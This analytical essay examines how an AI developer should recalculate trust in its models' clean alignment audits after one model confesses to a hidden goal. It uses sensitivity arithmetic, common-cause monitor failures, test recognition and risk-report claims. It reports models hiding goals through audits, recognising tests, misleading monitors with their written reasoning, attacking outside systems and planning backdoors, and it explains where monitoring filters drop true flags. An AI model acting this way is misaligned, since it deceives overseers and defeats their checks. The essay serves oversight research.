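| 10% | 74% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 65% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 20% | 8.2% |

The 3.6% from simple counting corresponds to about a 22% chance of sharing. A developer that thinks sharing is more likely than that should discount the other model's clean result by more than simple counting would.

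Models from one developer often have problems with the same cause because they share training material. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that some of its training runs had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Every model from such runs could therefore be harder to audit. The amount of flawed training material also seems to matter, since a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 exploitable environments misbehaved more severely in simulations than its production models did.

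A flaw in one model could be absent from another that had nearly the same training. For example, in February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared and repeated three days of training with changed environments.

Misbehaviour that appears in several test set-ups is more likely to come from the model's training than from one faulty test. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders when a partner's configuration error left the internet open, and again when UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. Models from different companies probably share some causes of misbehaviour, since GPT-6 Astra also tried to deliver malicious code in UK AISI's simulations. But a developer has much better evidence about its own training than about a competitor's,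 so it has less basis for estimating how likely a competitor's model is to share a cause.

The other models' capability matters most when the confessed model passed by recognising the test or hiding its aims. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 showed clear signs in its text of recognising a test in about 5% of its automated audit conversations. Souly and colleagues later measured 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5, using different tests. If a model passed an audit this way, its more capable successors could probably do the same, while much weaker models might not have been able to, so the developer should discount the clean results of its newest models most.

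Models that went through the same version of an audit also share its scenarios and judge model. Many of the results are also comparisons between models, so they depend on each other in a less obvious way. Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as having a similar profile on alignment measures to Mythos Preview, which it called its best-aligned model, and then described Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview confessed to a hidden goal, its resemblance to the other two would no longer be reassuring and would be a reason to investigate them.

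The reason for the miss tells a developer most about the other models:

- **Rare behaviour.** If repeated audits show that the auditors had a fair chance of catching the confessed model and were unlucky, the other clean results lose little beyond what the count takes away.
- **Untested situation.** Every model that faced the same scenarios has the same gap in its results, but the gap only hides misalignment in a model that would misbehave in the missing situation. After adding the exercise that would have exposed Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that other gaps probably remained.
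- **Lost evidence.** A judge model that misread the confessed model's transcripts may have misread everyone's. The developer can reread the archived transcripts of its other models, so this is the easiest loss of trust to reverse.
- **Accepted evidence.** Reviewers probably applied the same standard to other models. Rereading helps here too, but it should involve new reviewers.
- **Test recognition.** Rereading doesn't help here. This reason carries over to more capable models and is the hardest to rule out.

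### Several clean results

Developers rarely rely on a single check. Suppose an audit before release, monitoring of the model's work inside the company, and tests by an outside evaluator each miss 20% of misaligned models. If the three checks are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of misaligned models would get past all of them. With *p* at 10%, a model with three clean results would then have about a 0.09% chance of being misaligned.

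If there is also a 10% chance that a single cause makes all three checks miss, the joint miss rate becomes 0.9 × 0.8% + 10%, or 10.7%. The chance that the model is misaligned becomes 1.2%, about thirteen times as high as without the common cause. Adding a fourth check of the same kind would lower the joint miss rate only to 10.1%, while halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to 5.8%. A developer therefore gains more from adding one check that fails for different reasons than from adding several that share a cause of failure.

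A model that keeps its aims out of its written reasoning would be such a common cause, because audit judges, internal monitors and human reviewers all read that reasoning. Mythos 5's written reasoning misled both Anthropic's first investigation and a monitor that Anthropic tested on the record.

Several checks can also depend on the same flawed tool. According to Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim review of the August risk report, Anthropic's internal monitoring uses Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 to flag suspicious work. If one of these models confessed, Anthropic would have to doubt the monitoring as well as the model. A second stage filters the flags and reduces false positives about 185-fold, but in two cases it also threw out most of the true positives. People then read roughly 50 records a week. Misbehaviour that the filter classes as ordinary would never reach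 them, however many monitors had flagged it.

A long record of clean releases is also weaker evidence than a calculation with one fixed sensitivity would suggest, even if the models have nothing in common. After one miss, the first audit's real sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 92%. If it were known to be 67%, three misaligned models would all pass 3.7% of the time. Averaging over the whole range raises that to 7.1%, because an audit that is weak on one model is probably weak on the others.

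### How much to discount

People who accept this arithmetic could still disagree about how to treat the other clean results. One position is to discount all of them heavily, whatever caused the miss. The developer didn't expect this failure, or it would have fixed the audit, so it has little reason to think it now knows what the remaining failures are.

Anthropic has reasoned this way about a different safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company found a gap in its filters on platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic concluded that "other, similar issues unknown to us" had become more likely, and changed its published assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

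Mowshowitz gives another reason to discount clean results heavily. Anthropic maintains that test recognition only partly undermines its alignment assessments, but Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and "a lot more" if the model is dangerously misaligned. An audit's sensitivity depends only on how well it detects misaligned models, so evidence that test recognition makes little difference to ordinary models may be of little use in estimating it.

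These are good arguments for a larger discount than counting gives, but they don't make the audits worthless. An audit that missed a carefully hidden goal may still catch a careless saboteur. A developer that dismissed every clean result after one miss would treat a model that had passed a thorough audit like one that had barely been tested.

The second position is to discount clean results only for models to which the same cause applies. This makes the best use of what the developer can find out, and the developer can use it to decide which models to examine first. But it depends on a correct diagnosis. Anthropic's first diagnosis of its cybersecurity incidents, which it later withdrew, gave no reason to discount any other model's clean result.

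A developer can allow for this by estimating the probability that its diagnosis is right. Suppose it concludes that another model has only a 5% chance of sharing the cause. If it trusts the diagnosis completely, that model has a 2.5% chance of being misaligned despite its clean result. If it is 70% sure of the diagnosis and assumes even odds of a shared cause otherwise, the chance of a shared cause rises to 18.5% and the chance of misalignment to 3.3%. The discount is then still a little over a third of what even odds alone would call for.

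The third position is to change little, because auditors never claimed to rule out concealment. Treutlein and colleagues concluded only that Anthropic's audit would probably detect models that were overtly trying to sabotage the company, and they left hidden misalignment and models that recognize tests for future work. A reader who knew these limits might already have put the audit's sensitivity to hidden goals at 40%. One miss would lower that estimate to 33%, and the chance that a cleared model was misaligned would rise only from 6.3% to 6.9%.

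This position is consistent only if the person had been using 6.3% all along. If they had treated a clean result as leaving a 2.2% chance, they can't now say that nothing has changed. The position also applies only to concealment. Mythos 5 did not hide its attacks from Anthropic, so the limits of audits against hidden goals don't explain why its audit gave no warning.

The second position seems best once a developer has tested its diagnosis on the confessed model. Until then, it is reasonable to assume a 50% chance of sharing for models with similar training and capability and the same audit, which would put them at about 5.3% with these numbers. The chance of sharing should usually be lower for a much older or less capable model.

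### Whether a repaired audit can be trusted

A developer whose model has confessed will probably turn the details of the confession into new tests, as Anthropic did with the details of its incidents. The repaired audit will then catch that model, because the developer will keep adjusting the tests until it does.

That catch should not count as evidence of sensitivity. Counting the miss as a catch after the repair would change the record from three catches out of four to four out of four and raise the estimated sensitivity from 67% to 83%, making the audit look better than it did before anyone knew it had failed.

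A revealing test is much easier to find when you already know the answer. Treutlein and colleagues report, for example, that one saboteur model in their game, when given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors. Bowman, the human auditor, had not found this during the game.

To measure whether the repair works more generally, the developer needs misaligned models that the test writers have not seen. A second team could train several models with variations on the confessed trait and mix them with benign ones. The developer could also set aside some naturally flawed checkpoints for this purpose. If it has only the confessed model, it could at least write the tests from half of the situations that the model described and try them on the other half. This would show whether the tests work in new situations,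 but not whether they work on new models.

Counting only held-out cases, a repaired audit that caught five out of five would have an estimated sensitivity of 86%, and 1.6% of the models it cleared would be misaligned. If it caught three of the five, the figures would be 57% and 4.5%. Testing the audit on benign models matters as much as testing it on misaligned ones, because stricter tests may raise more false alarms.

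Without held-out cases, the developer can only guess how well the repair works. In the example with even odds, suppose the new tests have a 70% chance of restoring sensitivity to 80% on models that share the cause. A model cleared by the repaired audit would then have a 3.1% chance of being misaligned, which is much lower than 5.3% but still higher than the 2.2% the developer believed before the confession.

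Tests built around one model may also fit other models poorly. Anthropic cautions that models may misbehave at different rates in a scenario partly because nobody found the version most likely to bring out the behaviour in each one. The auditing agent should therefore adapt the new scenarios to each model. A model that passes a single fixed version has passed a weaker test than the one the confessed model failed.

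The repair loses value again if the developer trains later models on the new tests. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the August report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have overfitted to the alignment assessment. Mowshowitz is more worried, because a company that knows what it will measure tends to optimize for it even without training directly on the tests. Claude raises a similar concern in its review, which Anthropic included in the report.

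Anthropic has taken some precautions against this. When it built a monitor to stop models from escaping their training environments, it modified the monitor so that models would have no incentive to evade it. It also kept its biased-reasoning scenarios out of training. A developer could go further by splitting its new tests in half at random and giving only one half to the people who train its models. If the next model misbehaves in 2% of the shared tests and 12% of the withheld ones, its good result on the shared tests probably reflects training on them.

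None of this improves the clean results that older models already have. The developer has to run the repaired audit on those models, starting with the ones it still uses as judges or monitors, since their errors affect other results. If an older model passes, the developer should use the repaired audit's sensitivity in the formula. Also multiplying in the old clean result would count many of the same tests twice.

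### Risk reports that rest on clean audits

In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, finished in October 2025, Anthropic (2025) tried to set out why Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. It rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible" and relied on three claims about the model:

1. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.
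2. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

The third claim rested mainly on a clean audit. Anthropic argued that the audit deserved trust because its methods had caught the planted flaws in both exercises it had run, its tests were varied, and, in its experience, earlier models had behaved after release much as testing had suggested. It acknowledged that this was its first substantial audit of the kind and that it had probably missed or misstated significant traits.

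If Opus 4 had later confessed to a stable hidden goal and Anthropic had confirmed it, the third claim would be false. The two exercises would no longer be good evidence that the audit catches misalignment nobody planted. The second claim would also be doubtful, since the model would have kept a goal hidden through more than a dozen kinds of tests. The first claim might still hold, because a model can have a dangerous goal and still be bad at long tasks. Anthropic warned that weakening any one of its main supports could raise the risk substantially.

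Anthropic extended the pilot report to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, and it described those two models' recognition of tests as a warning sign. It expected that models might soon be able to subvert many of its alignment assessments, which could require it to redesign many of its methods.

Later reports kept much of the structure. Anthropic's February 2026 report again had separate arguments based on experience with earlier models and on the alignment assessment. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic clarified that some of the report's statements about risk covered only alignment failures similar to those already found in that model, not all future failures. A confession to a new kind of misalignment might not contradict such statements, which is a reason to check exactly what a rating covered before deciding that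 it was wrong.

The August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July and focuses on Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears in a wide range of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular ones. The table lists the claims a confession would affect most, with a summary of their support from *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a LessWrong post.

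| Claim in the August report | Main support | After a confirmed confession |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Models do badly at tasks that require concealment | Needs rewriting if the model deliberately hid its goal; otherwise little change |
| 3.1 Earlier models make unknown pervasive misalignment unlikely | Nobody had found any in them | Wrong as it stands if an earlier model confessed |
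| 3.2 Deliberately bad training makes it somewhat unlikely | The resulting misalignment was not subtle | Weaker, because a real case was subtle enough to pass |
| 3.3 The actual training is somewhat unlikely to have produced it | It would probably have shown during training | Needs a search for the cause in training |
| 3.4 The alignment assessment makes it unlikely | Clean audits | Needs a lower sensitivity, and the reason for the miss |
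| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar arguments, held with less confidence | Weaker, especially if the model recognised tests |
| 5. Harm is likely to be mitigated | Repeated attempts would probably trigger monitoring | Depends on whether monitors had caught anything |

The four parts of Claim 3 support the view that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but they are less independent than they look. Claim 3.1 assumes that Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment in earlier models, which in turn assumes Claim 1. The LessWrong post summarises much of the reasoning as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. That is sound as long as models can't hide misalignment, so a confession from a model that did hide it would weaken several claims at once. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert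 capabilities than Anthropic believes.

A developer could avoid some of the rewriting by calling the confessed trait context-dependent, since Claim 3 covers only pervasive misalignment and would remain true. Mowshowitz objects to this distinction because the context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Such a model could misbehave in most of its real work and still count as context-dependent. The developer should therefore revise both claims, or decide before any confession which of them would be false of a model that behaves well only in tests.

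Claim 5 may be the easiest to test. It assumes that a model trying to do harm would need several attempts, that many of them would be monitored, and that a monitor would detect at least one. A confessed model's records would show whether monitors had missed its sabotage or people had dismissed the warnings. Suppose the model had sabotaged 50 monitored tasks without being flagged. If detection were independent across tasks, the developer could reject, at the 5% level, any detection rate above about 6% per task.

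*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues for relying less on pre-deployment testing in any case. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only in the monitored use that followed. The Institute concludes that testing is still necessary, but control should centre on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. In the August report, that would mean putting more weight on Claim 5 and less on Claim 3.4. The change would help only if monitoring could catch models that had fooled the audit, which the developer could test using a confessed model.

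It is harder to say how the overall rating should change. Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, and would lean towards "medium" for the August report. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic said it understood the routes to harm too poorly to agree on a precise probability. Without numbers, no one can tell whether a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 67% would move a model to the next category. Anthropic could still commit in advance to a simple rule. For example, after a confirmed miss, it could raise the rating by one level for every model that passed the same version of the audit, until it had found the cause and checked whether those models shared it.

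Outside reviewers would need more than the report to check such a revision. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review for METR on the report alone. Anthropic could veto the review's publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A reviewer with only the report can judge whether its claims follow from the evidence it presents. To judge whether that evidence still holds after a confession, the reviewer would also need the audited checkpoints, the original transcripts and the results for other models.
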